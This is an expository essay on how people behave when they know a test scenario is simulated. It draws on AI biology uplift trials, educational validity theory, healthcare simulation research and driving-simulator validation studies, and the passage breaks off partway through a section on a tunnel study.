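# How people behave when they know a test scenario is simulated, and how researchers check

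## What response-process evidence is, and what knowing about a simulation can change

When researchers can't observe a dangerous task directly, they often have people perform an imitation of it and treat what those people do as evidence about the real thing. In the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The tasks included growing a standard line of human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. Participants had passed a safety course, worked in a laboratory that was already stocked, and earned an hourly wage with a bonus for completing the study. Their results matter because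 someone with equally little training might want to make a pathogen and might ask an AI system for help.

Going from the volunteer to the stranger requires an inference, and people make similar ones whenever they judge a pilot by how he handles an engine failure in a flight simulator or a medical student by how she resuscitates a mannequin. These examinees all know that the situation is artificial. That knowledge could change how much risk they take, how hard they try and what they are trying to achieve. If it does, their scores don't mean what the testers suppose.

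The laboratory trial was an uplift study. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for experiments, mostly randomised, that measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. The comparison group usually keeps basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests. The stranger already has a search engine, so what matters is how much AI adds to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early example, in which the AI company Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Anthropic's model Claude. The same page lists no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google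 DeepMind. Uplift results inform decisions about releasing models. In its 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released, Anthropic includes uplift trials in the evidence given to the officer who makes the final ruling on risk. In one of them, biologists with doctoral-level training wrote a protocol for recovering a virus. Those using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

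### Response processes and the other evidence for validity

Specialists in educational testing have studied what can be inferred from scores for longer than anyone in AI, and their vocabulary carries over fairly well. Their main reference work is the 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association published jointly with other professional bodies. It defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular purpose, so a test is neither valid nor invalid by itself. The volunteer's success may be good evidence that AI helps beginners keep cells alive but poor evidence about what the stranger could do, and each interpretation needs its own support.

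The *Standards* list five sources of support: the content of the test, its internal structure (whether the parts relate to one another as the theory predicts), the relation of its scores to other variables, the consequences of using it, and evidence about response processes. A response process is what an examinee thinks and does to produce the performance that testers score. Ercikan and Pellegrino, in *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017), include under this heading how people interpret a task, which steps they follow, what knowledge they draw on, how they use the materials provided, and whether they engage with the task or merely guess.

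An example from the *Standards* shows why this can matter even when every answer is correct. Suppose a test is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, but pupils solve the problems with a standard procedure that works only on these particular items. Researchers could not tell this from the scores. They would have to look at the pupils' working, ask them how they solved the problems, have them think aloud, or examine records such as response times and eye movements. Hong and colleagues have an unusual amount of such evidence, because they kept chat logs and search histories for all 39 sessions of their trial. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, trace interest in how people arrive at their answers back to the origin of validity theory, yet Ercikan and Pellegrino still described the use of such data in test validation as rare.

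In an uplift study, how a volunteer worked matters because the study's claim is about somebody else in other circumstances. The claim assumes, for example, that the volunteer was really trying and that she did not rely on some convenience of the laboratory that the other person would lack. The *Standards* allow that the process is sometimes irrelevant, because several routes lead to a solution and the testers care only whether the examinee reached one. An uplift study would fit that exception if its claim were only about whether the volunteer could make a working virus.

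*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and recommends that uplift studies aim to describe how AI changes what people do. Its researchers gave up on formal hypothesis tests after running volunteers through a test protocol. They argue that regulators do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. That seems a little too strong when a developer publishes numerical marks like the 1.8 failures above, but a result close to such a mark is hard to interpret without a description of how AI changed what participants did.

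### Measuring too much and measuring too little

In testing, a construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something else. In a driving simulator, people who play a lot of racing games may steer better because they are used to judging speed from a screen, and a researcher who treats their scores as a measure of skill on the road will overrate them. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of what it is supposed to cover. For example, a driver could do well in a simulator that offers only empty motorways in daylight without having to deal with a cyclist.

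Uplift studies can have both problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an AI system can raise scores through superficial fluency or length of text, with no gain in the skill being tested. Two trials illustrate possible underrepresentation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked on biology problems at a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the Cambridge trial, where beginners did hands-on laboratory work, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how many people finished the core sequence of tasks. The computer problems may leave out most of what makes laboratory work hard. The comparison is loose, though, because the trials used different tasks and measures, and very few people in either group of the laboratory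 trial finished the sequence.

When examinees know they are in a simulation, the test can measure something it shouldn't or miss something it should measure. If some people relax because nothing is at stake and others do not, part of the spread in scores reflects that difference in temperament. If nobody in the simulator is ever afraid, the test does not measure how people perform under fear.

### What people can do and what they usually do

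In 1988, the psychologists Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli distinguished between typical and maximum performance at work. Typical performance is what people do from day to day, when they give little thought to evaluation. Maximum performance is what they do when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort for only a short time. Nearly everybody is then highly motivated, so the remaining differences between people should mostly reflect ability. A short assessment therefore shows what people can do, but may be a weak guide to what they will do from day to day.

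Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this on 138 students who spent an hour and a half looking up prices on the websites of two computer-hardware retailers. The task was deliberately tedious, and another eight students walked out, giving up their reward. Participants worked alone on computers that also had games and open internet access, and no one told them to hurry. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes on the pretext of checking how they were doing, and left.

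While the experimenter watched, participants spent 82% of the time on the task, compared with 70% before the visit and 59% after it. They also clicked faster and entered 0.87 correct prices a minute, compared with 0.65 before and 0.70 after. Observation increased their effort but did not improve their search strategy. On a measure of how efficiently they moved between products and retailers, they scored 1.20 during the visit, no better than before it and significantly worse than the 1.37 they reached afterwards. Performance also reflected ability more closely under observation, as the 1988 account predicts. Scores on a short knowledge quiz correlated .50 with performance during the visit, but only .33 before it and .25 after.

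Five minutes of price-hunting by students is limited evidence for a general claim, but the wider literature is consistent with it. A meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), estimated a correlation of .42 between typical and maximum job performance, so either one accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other.

It isn't obvious which of the two an uplift study measures. The volunteer in Cambridge knew that researchers would evaluate her samples, but she came in for four hours a day over eight weeks, and people don't keep up exam-level effort for that long. A two-day planning exercise is closer to the maximum end. It also isn't obvious which one a reader should want. The maximum seems the right measure for a determined attacker, but a paid volunteer in her sixth week may be performing well below her maximum.

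### Four things an examinee may know

Someone who knows that a scenario is simulated may know that no harm can follow, that she is being observed, how the scoring works, and what the researchers hope to find. She can know some of these things without knowing the others. If the camera is hidden, for example, she can know that no harm can follow without knowing that she is being observed. A candidate in a real driving test knows that she is being observed and how the scoring works, but her mistakes could still cause harm.

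The absence of harm in a simulation would most plainly affect risk-taking. A driver might overtake where she would otherwise wait, since after a crash she only has to restart. Effort could fall too, because much ordinary care (checking a mirror, changing gloves) exists to prevent harm. Strategy could also change, since trial and error is more attractive when failure has few consequences. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts at each task, with materials from a stocked inventory, whereas someone working in secret, who must buy every reagent and could infect himself, has reason to plan for longer and attempt less. A volunteer may also willingly carry out a step that she would refuse if the product were dangerous.

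Being observed probably has the opposite effect on effort, as it did with the price-hunters. It might also make people more cautious, or at least eager to look cautious, and lead them to choose methods they could defend to an observer. An examinee who knows both that nothing can go wrong and that someone is watching is under opposite pressures, and reasoning alone can't establish which is stronger.

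Knowing how a simulation is scored mainly changes participants' strategy. If an examiner ticks a box each time a pilot calls out a check, the pilot can learn to call out checks without properly reading the instruments. If the score rewards speed and ignores near misses, participants can score higher by taking risks. They may stop trying once they reach the pass mark, or go well beyond it when money depends on the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cautions that proper incentives may dramatically affect how participants in uplift studies perform. Hiding the scoring rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because people will guess at the rule and some will guess wrong.

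Random assignment doesn't always remove the effect of knowing that a test is simulated. Both groups in an uplift study know that the exercise is harmless and that researchers are watching, but whether the effect on their scores cancels out in the comparison depends on how the researchers express the result. Suppose an internet-only group would score 25 points in ordinary conditions and an AI group would score 50. If observation adds 10 points to everyone, the groups score 35 and 60. The difference is still 25 points, but the ratio drops from 2 to about 1.7. Some decisions have used ratios. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's expert uplift trials the ratio rose from 1.82 with Opus 4 to 1.97 with its successor, Opus 4.5, against a threshold of 2 that the company had registered beforehand. When ratios are this close to the threshold, a modest shift common to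 both groups could determine whether a model crosses it.

What the researchers hope to find is the hardest of the four to deal with, because the groups are not in the same position. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a study's purpose demand characteristics, and participants who notice them may try to produce the expected result or resist it. The cue is hard to miss in an uplift study because, as Paskov and colleagues point out, it is often infeasible to conceal from people whether they are using an AI system. A volunteer who has one and expects it to help may persist through a failed attempt that would otherwise have stopped her, while a volunteer with only a search engine may decide that she is in the group expected to do worse and try less hard. The resulting gap between them then appears in the results as uplift.

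## Theory and interviews from healthcare simulation: agreeing to treat the scenario as real

Trainee doctors and nurses often practise emergencies on a manikin, a life-size model of a patient, so their teachers have had to work out how people act in a situation they know is simulated. Much of the theory that teachers now use comes from a 2007 paper by the psychologist Peter Dieckmann and the anaesthetists David Gaba and Marcus Rall. They argue that a simulation can be real to someone in one respect and unreal in another, so asking how realistic it is overall doesn't help much.

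### Three modes of reality

Lecture slides by Dieckmann define three modes in which people can take a situation as real. The physical mode covers anything measurable in centimetres, grams and seconds. The semantical mode covers information, concepts and the relations between them. *Expert opinions on the authenticity of moulage in simulation*, a study of make-up that imitates wounds, gives the example that if a patient bleeds, his blood pressure should fall. The phenomenal mode is a person's direct experience of the situation.

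Suppose a resident (a doctor in specialist training) leads the resuscitation of a manikin in cardiac arrest, and its skin stays pink throughout. In the physical mode this is wrong, because a real patient would turn pale or blue. In the semantical mode the pink skin may matter very little. The monitor shows a rhythm that can't pump blood, there is no pulse, and an instructor can mention that the lips are blue. From these facts the resident can work out that the patient needs chest compressions and an electric shock, as she would on a ward. A normal blood pressure on the monitor would matter more, since it would contradict everything else she knows about the patient. In the phenomenal mode, she may feel that a man is dying in front of her, or that she is a trainee being watched by colleagues, or each in turn. Whether the pink skin disturbs that experience probably depends on her habits. It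 may bother a doctor who usually notices a patient's colour before looking at any monitor more than it would bother a student.

One of Dieckmann's slides gives a formula for the gap: Simulation = (Reality − X) + Y. Here X is the change of colour, and Y is the voice that announces it. *Method matters* (2017), a study of teamwork training, found that teams needed such announcements, for instance about a rash or the state of the abdomen, before they could treat the manikin as the case their teachers intended. But a resident who is told that the lips are blue no longer has to notice it, so the scenario tests how she responds to the sign but not whether she would have seen it.

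### The fiction contract and the illusions of virtual reality

Trainees need something to help them treat a simulation as real despite its remaining differences from reality, and Dieckmann and his co-authors called this a fiction contract. The instructors in *Infant Trauma Management in the Emergency Department* reviewed one with their trainees before a simulated case. They described it as an agreement to proceed as if the simulation were real while acknowledging that it was not. They also went over the manikin's technical limits and explained that the results would be used only for learning.

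People can interpret the same contract differently. *Simulation-based education* (Alinier and Oriot, 2022) is a debate article that draws on the authors' long experience as simulation educators. They warn that most learners may apply the contract to hands-on procedures and forget that it also covers professional conduct and how they talk to patients and colleagues. Two trainees could then get different marks for communication because one thought it silly to comfort a manikin. That would be construct-irrelevant variance, a difference in scores caused by something other than the skill being assessed, and no one could detect it from the scores alone.

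Virtual-reality research has two related concepts, which Mel Slater named in 2009. Place illusion is the sensation of being in the place a headset displays, and plausibility illusion is the sensation that the events there are really happening. Users can have both sensations while knowing that both are illusions. Place illusion depends largely on whether the display changes as it should when the user turns her head or bends down. Plausibility illusion depends on whether events respond to her and fit what she knows about such situations, so it overlaps with semantical realism. Place illusion has less of a counterpart in a simulated ward, because the trainee is standing in a real room with a bed and a monitor.

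A fiction contract differs from an illusion in that people agree to it and can let it lapse. A user at the edge of a virtual cliff may step back before she has decided to, but a trainee has to keep choosing to treat a manikin as a dying patient, and she can stop whenever something distracts her. Slater claimed that people under both illusions tend to respond as if the situation were real, which he had explored in a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. The fiction contract gives less reason to expect realistic behaviour, because a trainee can keep to it and still only be acting as she thinks a good doctor would.

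### Resemblance and function

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator looks, sounds and feels like the real thing. Psychological fidelity usually means how far a simulation evokes the thinking and feelings of the real task, whatever it looks like, but Burford (2023), in *Interprofessional simulation as an enhancement of psychological fidelity*, prefers to reserve the term for the learner's subjective perception of the simulator's realism. A simulation can have psychological fidelity in one sense but not the other. For example, a trainee may find a scenario entirely believable but still think about it differently from a real emergency because she expects help to arrive on schedule.

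Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, argued that teachers should stop using the word fidelity. It had come to mean how much a simulator looks, feels and acts like a human patient, but in several studies the degree of fidelity appeared to be independent of how well people learned. They wanted teachers to speak separately of physical resemblance and functional task alignment, which is how closely the simulator's demands on people match those of the real setting. By this standard, a piece of rubber that requires the right hand movements is a good simulator for stitching, and a lifelike manikin without a wrist pulse is a poor one for learning to find a pulse. Grierson (2014), replying in *Information processing, specificity of practice, and the transfer of learning*, agreed that medical educators had misconstrued fidelity and lacked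 evidence that realistic simulators were better, but he defended the concept.

Functional alignment seems the more useful idea, provided that "function" includes decisions as well as hand movements. The Cambridge laboratory trial closely matched the real task in bench technique, but matched it much less closely in choices that depend on danger or secrecy.

### What trainees say they were thinking

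Two interview studies give a fairly detailed picture of what people think while they keep to the contract. Stokes-Parish, Duvivier and Jolly (2020), in *How does moulage contribute to medical students' perceived engagement in simulation?*, recruited 33 students from the last two years of an Australian medical degree. Each treated a manikin representing a man who had crashed his mountain bike. The researchers randomised the students to a manikin with realistic wounds, crude wounds or no wounds. For the manikin without wounds, an actor playing a nurse described the injuries. Straight afterwards, interviewers used video of the session to help the students recall what they had been thinking. Kauppi, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring realism in high-fidelity ambulance simulation*, studied 16 Swedish ambulance clinicians working in pairs. Each pair answered a simulated emergency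 call, treated an actor playing a breathless patient, and then gave a joint interview of 10 to 20 minutes.

Both groups expected something to go wrong. Some of the students expected the manikin to "crash" because their earlier simulations had ended in resuscitation, and one called it a classic. The ambulance clinicians, whose training scenarios had usually grown harder as they went on, anticipated a twist and stayed ready for it, but none came. If an examiner had been scoring vigilance, both groups would have earned marks for knowing how simulations usually go, which doesn't help with a real patient, who may never get worse.

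The students also treated the nurse's remarks as hints. When she mentioned something, one student reasoned that it must be the main thing, and another concluded that he or she had missed something. They took her remarks as evidence about the script, whereas a nurse's remark on a ward is evidence about the patient. An instructor who has the nurse mention a bruise only because the simulation doesn't show it may therefore give away the diagnosis.

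A missing sign can also leave students unsure whether the patient lacks it or the simulation can't show it. One student who worked with the crude wounds could not tell whether the patient was supposed to have a bruise or really had none, and had to assume. Nursing students in focus groups for *The art of balancing* (2020) said they had been unsure whether their manikin could vomit or only make the sound. Several of the Australian students described stepping out of the scenario to settle such questions and then stepping back in. A student wondering what the manikin can do looks much the same as one weighing two diagnoses, so an assessor who marks these pauses as clinical hesitation would sometimes be wrong.

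Experienced people had trouble with things they normally do without thinking. One ambulance clinician said that during the first half-minute of conversation he holds the patient's wrist and listens to their breathing without mentioning it. In the simulation, clinicians had to ask aloud for some readings, which a facilitator then supplied. A student reported the reverse problem. Practical examinations had given the student a habit of announcing every action, which the student considered bad clinically.

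Kauppi and colleagues also found that clinicians accepted some unrealistic details much more readily than others. They tolerated imitation drug vials, an unfamiliar equipment bag and small fixed cameras. They were more bothered by not having driven to the scene, because crews normally use the drive to plan and get into the right frame of mind. They were also bothered that the patient did not seem ill enough, and they lacked their usual sense of urgency. One said, "She's not actually sick." They also couldn't quite forget the cameras. Some thought they had talked more and worked more slowly than usual, while one thought people check things off faster in a simulation. Without recordings of the same crews on real calls, we can't tell which of these impressions was right.

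Some features did help participants treat the scenario as real. The clinicians praised the live actor, whose distress they could read from a distance. In *How interprofessional simulation supports medical students’ transition to clinical practice* (2026), medical students mentioned monitor alarms and having to phone for help and wait for an answer. A manikin that spoke with their teacher's voice had the opposite effect on nursing students in *Empowering future nurses* (2025), and one student called it "extra unnatural". These accounts fit the theory reasonably well, since people seem to need a coherent situation that responds to them more than perfect props.

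Fear of looking incompetent in front of colleagues can also prevent engagement, and it has little to do with realism. Participants in *What can simulation educators learn from the reluctant participant?* (2025) described this anxiety as intense, and one felt "paralysed" on arrival. Such a participant may accept the patient as real but still think mostly about her reputation. Researchers could detect her fear from her heart rate and stress hormones, but these measures wouldn't tell them whether she feared for the patient or for her reputation.

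Even a willing participant probably treats the scenario as real only some of the time. *Measuring participants' immersion in healthcare simulation* (2016) describes a study by Horcik and colleagues, who sorted participants' concerns into those close to the real job and those close to the simulated one. The second kind was always present, and the group concluded that it could not observe stable immersion. Classifying a whole session as accepted or rejected may therefore be a mistake, because a participant who believes in the patient can start looking for the script a minute later.

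All of these reports come from people whom researchers asked about realism shortly after the simulations. Kauppi and colleagues acknowledge that a colleague's presence and a wish to give acceptable answers may have shaped the interviews. The reports are good evidence that people have such thoughts, but weak evidence of how often they have them or how much the thoughts change what they do.

### Whether acceptance changes behaviour

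If the theory is right, people who accept the fiction more deeply should behave more as they do in practice. The Australian experiment partly tests this, because the researchers varied the realism and recorded both opinions and actions. Students with the realistic wounds rated the scenario as more realistic, but all three groups said they felt engaged, and their immersion did not differ significantly when the first author scored the videos. In the detailed results, the groups also did not differ significantly in how quickly they acted, although the abstract reports that they did.

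Five of the ten students who saw realistic wounds put on gloves, compared with two of the thirteen who saw crude ones and one of the nine who saw none. Students said in interviews that the sight of blood had reminded them to. But only 60% of the realistic group felt the patient's abdomen, compared with 89% and 100% of the other two groups. Stokes-Parish and colleagues suggest that the other injuries competed for attention, which may well happen with real casualties too. The samples were about half the size the researchers had calculated they needed, and nobody observed the same students treating real patients, so the experiment can't show which group behaved more as it would with real patients.

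In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber and colleagues (2022) interviewed obstetrics residents after a scenario in which a supervising physician endorsed a wrong decision. A more senior resident, whom the participant knew, played the supervisor. The residents' accounts suggest that they still treated the supervisor's authority as real. They described the hierarchy as palpable, and one said she had not objected because the other person was staff and she was a trainee.

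A randomised trial by Friedman and colleagues, also from 2022, suggests that knowing about the pretence can still affect how people behave, even if they feel the hierarchy. The researchers put 44 second-year anaesthesia trainees into a simulated airway emergency in which a consultant (a senior specialist) made wrong decisions. Half believed the consultant was another subject of the study, and the other half knew the consultant was acting. The researchers graded each trainee's strongest challenge from 1 (saying nothing) to 6 (trying to take over the case). The median was 5 among trainees who knew about the acting and 4 among those who did not.

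So trainees stood up to authority more firmly when they knew it was pretend. A hospital that used the open version to test whether its trainees would speak up would probably overrate them. The deceived trainees may instead have held back to avoid spoiling a colleague's test. They also knew the patient was a manikin, and the trial had no comparison with a real operating theatre. Still, the trial shows that changing what people believed about the scenario changed how they behaved, which interviews about realism cannot show.

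This may not matter much for teaching. *From Realism to Learner Engagement* (2026) points to studies in which simulators of different fidelity produced similar performance and decisions, and attributes learners' engagement despite the defects to the fiction contract. A teacher needs trainees to concentrate, practise the right steps and think about what went wrong. If a student leaves her gloves off because the manikin is clean, the instructor can raise it in the discussion afterwards, and the student may learn more from the lapse than from getting it right.

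An assessor cannot use the lapse in that way. She has to decide whether the student's bare hands show carelessness or a sensible response to clean plastic, because the two explanations predict different conduct on a ward. Finding the same scores on a cheap simulator and an expensive one does not help her, because behaviour in both might differ from practice to the same degree. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure how far each person accepted the fiction and then compare her behaviour in the simulator with her behaviour at work. The studies above did not do this. They support the claim that a well-run contract improves the reported experience and probably the learning, but whether it also makes behaviour in the simulator more representative of behaviour at work is an open question.

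### Surprise, death and consent

If knowing about the simulation is the problem, one remedy is to tell people less. Almost every scenario conceals something, because trainees can't practise making a diagnosis they already know. Alinier and Oriot call this benevolent deception and defend it on the grounds that learners have agreed to enter a realistic situation, that they benefit from it, and that a considerate discussion afterwards can repair any feeling of having been tricked. In *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Deception in Simulation*, Calhoun, Pian-Smith and colleagues note that some educators regard deceptive techniques as essential while others question whether they are necessary.

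Much of the argument has been about whether a manikin should be allowed to die unexpectedly. Many trainees assume that it won't. Several of the medical students and nursing trainees interviewed for *Experiences of medical students and nursing trainees from unexpected death through simulation* (2023) had heard that patients should not die in a simulation, so the death surprised them more. They valued the shock because it drew out unrehearsed reactions. Supporters add that death prepares trainees for the ward, and that no other ending is believable after bad enough mistakes. Opponents reply that trainees may see the death as a punishment, lose sight of the lesson, and refuse to come back.

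Trials have not settled whether a simulated patient's unexpected death harms learning. Khanduja, Bould and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Unexpected Death in a Simulation Scenario on Skill Retention, Stress*, analysed 46 Canadian residents who each led a team through a simulated 13-minute cardiac arrest. The manikin died whatever they did for 24 of them and recovered for the other 22. The deaths made residents more anxious and unhappy at the time but had no measurable effect on the skills they retained. Three months later, both groups averaged 29.4 on a crisis-management scale that runs from 6 to 42. Khanduja and colleagues also discuss two earlier trials with medical students, one that found poorer learning after a simulated death and one that found no effect.

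Another randomised trial, *Exposure to Simulated Mortality Affects Resident Performance During Assessment Scenarios*, had a more favourable result. Residents did better in later assessments if the manikin's survival had varied and had depended more on their performance. Those whose manikins always died were more anxious at the assessment, scoring 43 compared with 37 in each of the other groups. Perhaps trainees learn from a death that follows from a mistake but are only upset by one that happens whatever they do, which would also explain the null result in Canada. *Simulated Mortality* (2017), a review that urges educators to use simulated death, likewise emphasises letting trainees fail and see the consequences.

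These trials measured learning, so they provide little evidence on whether the possibility of death makes behaviour more natural. In the Canadian trial, the raters' recordings stopped before the manikin's fate became clear. The interviews provide better evidence on this. If an assessor never lets a manikin die, trainees can keep counting on the patient's survival, which no doctor can do with a real patient.

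Unannounced drills go further, because staff may at first think the emergency is real. They are meant to show how people act when they haven't prepared for an examination and must work with whatever equipment and colleagues are there. Alinier and Oriot list such drills among the causes of learners' feeling deceived, since there is no immediate consent. Their defence of deception fits these drills poorly, because it relies on a fiction contract that nobody on the ward has just agreed to. A hospital could ask staff in advance to accept that drills may come at any time, which would restore some consent but make the drills less of a surprise. The argument that deception benefits the learner is also weaker when the drill is for research.

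Some researchers measure the quality of care by having trained actors present a standard illness to a clinician. *Simulated patients and their reality* (2022) explains that the encounter does not have to match a real patient in every respect, as long as it is real from the clinician's point of view. Actors hide the simulation from clinicians more completely than any manikin could, but they can safely present only some conditions.

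Deception may also spoil the next simulation. In one exercise, the emergency physician Victoria Brazil and her team prepared for a single trauma patient. More casualties arrived, then news of toxic gas, and colleagues who knew the plan pretended to collapse. In *Trickery or training?* (Brazil, 2022), she recalls that the discussion afterwards was useful, but that she still felt tricked and began to wonder what other deceptions the rest of the session might hold. A participant who suspects more tricks is watching the organisers as well as the patient, much like the students who waited for their manikin to crash.

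## Side-by-side comparisons of simulated and real driving and flying

To learn whether people behave in a simulator as they do in reality, researchers need to record the same behaviour in both. This is fairly easy for driving, because instruments in a car can log its speed and position much as a simulator does. Researchers have made such comparisons since the 1970s, many of them about speed. Flying is harder to compare, and there are very few records of pilots' riskiest decisions in real flights.

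### Absolute and relative validity

Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, use two standards that they trace to a 1982 paper by G. J. Blaauw. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as the road. It has relative validity if a change in conditions moves the measure in the same direction and by a similar amount as on the road.

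Let R₁ and R₂ be drivers' mean speeds on the road before and after some change, such as a new warning sign, and let S₁ and S₂ be their mean speeds in the simulator before and after the same change. Absolute validity requires S₁ ≈ R₁ and S₂ ≈ R₂. Relative validity requires only that S₂ − S₁ has the same sign as R₂ − R₁ and is roughly the same size.

Suppose the warning lowers speeds from 50 to 42 km/h on the road and from 58 to 49 km/h in the simulator. The simulator fails the absolute standard because its speeds are 8 and 7 km/h too high. The drops are 8 km/h on the road and 9 km/h in the simulator, which is close enough for most purposes. As a percentage, though, the drop is slightly smaller in the simulator, at 15.5% compared with 16% on the road. If the starting speeds were further apart, whether the simulator passed could depend on whether the drops were compared in km/h or as percentages.

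A town could rely on this simulator to learn whether the sign slows drivers down, but would get the wrong answer about whether they will pass a school at under 45 km/h. Uplift studies involve both kinds of question. Relative validity is enough to estimate how much AI adds to a volunteer's performance, but comparing results with a fixed threshold, such as Anthropic's 1.8 critical failures, requires absolute validity.

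Real comparisons often show the same pattern as the example, although people don't always drive faster in the simulator. In *Perceptual Countermeasures*, Fildes, Godley and colleagues compared drivers in an instrumented car with a similar group in a simulator, at sites with and without rumble strips across the road. Both groups slowed down for the strips in much the same way, but the group in the real car generally drove faster.

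### Showing that two speeds are the same

Many researchers treat a simulator as having absolute validity if they find no statistically significant difference between simulated and real performance. *Speed perception and actual speed in a driving simulator and real world* defines absolute validity this way. Groeger and Murphy point out in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* that a study may find no significant difference only because it was too small to detect one.

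In a hypothetical study, 16 people drive both on the road and in a simulator. They average 4 km/h faster in the simulator, and the standard deviation of their individual differences is 10 km/h. The standard error is then 10/√16 = 2.5 km/h, and the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −1.3 to 9.3 km/h. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant and the simulator passes. But the interval also includes 9 km/h, a difference too large to count as the same speed.

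An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so a small sample makes it harder for the simulator to pass, whereas it makes the ordinary test easier. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the largest difference that would not matter, say 3 km/h in either direction. They can claim equivalence only if the data rule out a larger difference, which usually means that the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −3 and +3. For the 16 drivers, the interval runs from about −0.4 to 8.4, so the result is inconclusive. With 100 drivers, the same spread and an average difference of 1 km/h, it would run from −0.7 to 2.7, and the simulator would pass.

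An experiment by Knapper and colleagues shows that the same problem affects relative validity. Sixteen people drove a route around The Hague twice in an instrumented car, and a copy of it twice in a simulator with three screens and no motion. The simulator did not have absolute validity for speed. On city streets with a limit of 50 km/h, people averaged about 45 km/h on the road and 52 in the simulator, and on the motorway they averaged 101 and 104.

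Drivers also went faster with a paper map than with a navigation system, by 2.5 km/h on the road and 0.7 km/h in the simulator. The two effects did not differ significantly, and the researchers took this as evidence of relative validity. The effects were in the same direction, but the one in the simulator was less than a third as large, and 16 people are far too few to establish that the effects are equal in size. In the 50 km/h zones, the effect of a phone conversation on speed fell just short of differing significantly between road and simulator (p = .052), and one more driver might have made the difference significant.

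The number of wrong turns matched much more closely between the road and the simulator than speed did. Drivers with the map averaged 1.5 wrong turns on the road and 1.44 in the simulator, and those with the navigation system made almost none in either. Reading a map takes much the same thinking in both places, whereas choosing a speed also depends on how fast the car seems to be going and what might happen in a crash.

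### How often simulators pass

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that directly compared simulated with on-road driving, using measures such as average speed, speed variation, lane position, errors and overall performance. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies, and the results were not valid in a third. That is a lot of failures for such a common research tool, and the true share may be higher, since laboratories that validate their own simulators have some interest in finding them valid.

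An earlier, more reassuring review, *Simulator Validity* (Mullen, Charlton and colleagues, 2011), concluded that behaviour in simulators doesn't exactly replicate behaviour on the road but approximates it well enough for most research, training and assessment. By Groeger and Murphy's count, only six of the review's 33 studies showed absolute validity. Mullen and colleagues also advised validating each simulator for the particular behaviour and group of drivers it will be used to study.

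How closely simulated driving matches real driving depends on the measure and the road. Knapper and colleagues list 16 earlier studies of speed, of which 11 showed relative validity and only one showed clear absolute validity. Four showed neither, and two of those involved driving at night. Lane position can also differ between the simulator and the road, perhaps because drivers in most simulators can't feel the vehicle moving sideways.

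In *Driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads* (2008), 40 people drove a simulated copy of a road near Rome. Their speeds matched those of real traffic at nine demanding places, but they drove faster than real traffic at the two easiest. The absence of danger may explain this difference. A tight bend limits how fast anyone can go, but on an easy stretch the limit is mostly the driver's own restraint, so the lack of danger would probably matter more there. Drivers may also misjudge their speed more on a screen when there is little to steer around. Comparing speeds alone can't separate the two explanations.

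Wynne and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between a simulator's fidelity and its validity, which suggests that equipment is not the main problem. In the list by Knapper and colleagues, simulators that move seem to have a slight advantage, but in one comparison drivers' speeds matched those on the road in a simple simulator and were too low in an advanced one.

*Replicating Test Track Protocols in a Simulator*, by Brown, Marshall and colleagues, gives some reason to think that a test's procedure matters more than its setting. Two earlier studies had disagreed about crash warnings. Only a tightening seat belt helped drivers on a test track, but a warning sound also helped in a simulator. Brown and colleagues repeated the track procedure in one of the world's most advanced simulators, which carries a whole car inside a moving dome. Drivers followed another car while reading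 numbers off a screen to their side. As they looked away, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle.

When the researchers matched the procedure on the test track and in the simulator, they judged the results to be similar. According to people who coded the videos, drivers looked back at the road with an average of 1.03 seconds left before a collision on the track and 1.16 seconds in the simulator. Measured with an eye tracker, however, the simulator figure was only 0.44 seconds, so the agreement depends on how glances are measured. The researchers also replaced the simulated test track with a simulated road and found no significant difference in where drivers looked. Drivers know they are in a study both on a test track and in a simulator, so comparing them can't reveal a change in behavior that this knowledge causes in both.

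### Cars and trucks in the same tunnel

Lioi, Portera and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Driving Simulator for Road Tunnel Behavioural Studies*, avoided that difficulty by using ordinary traffic. They measured the speed and position of vehicles from security-camera footage of the Fréjus tunnel, a 13-kilometre road tunnel between Italy and France with a limit of 70 km/h. They then built a virtual copy of the tunnel, in which 15 people drove a car and 20 professionals drove a heavy truck.

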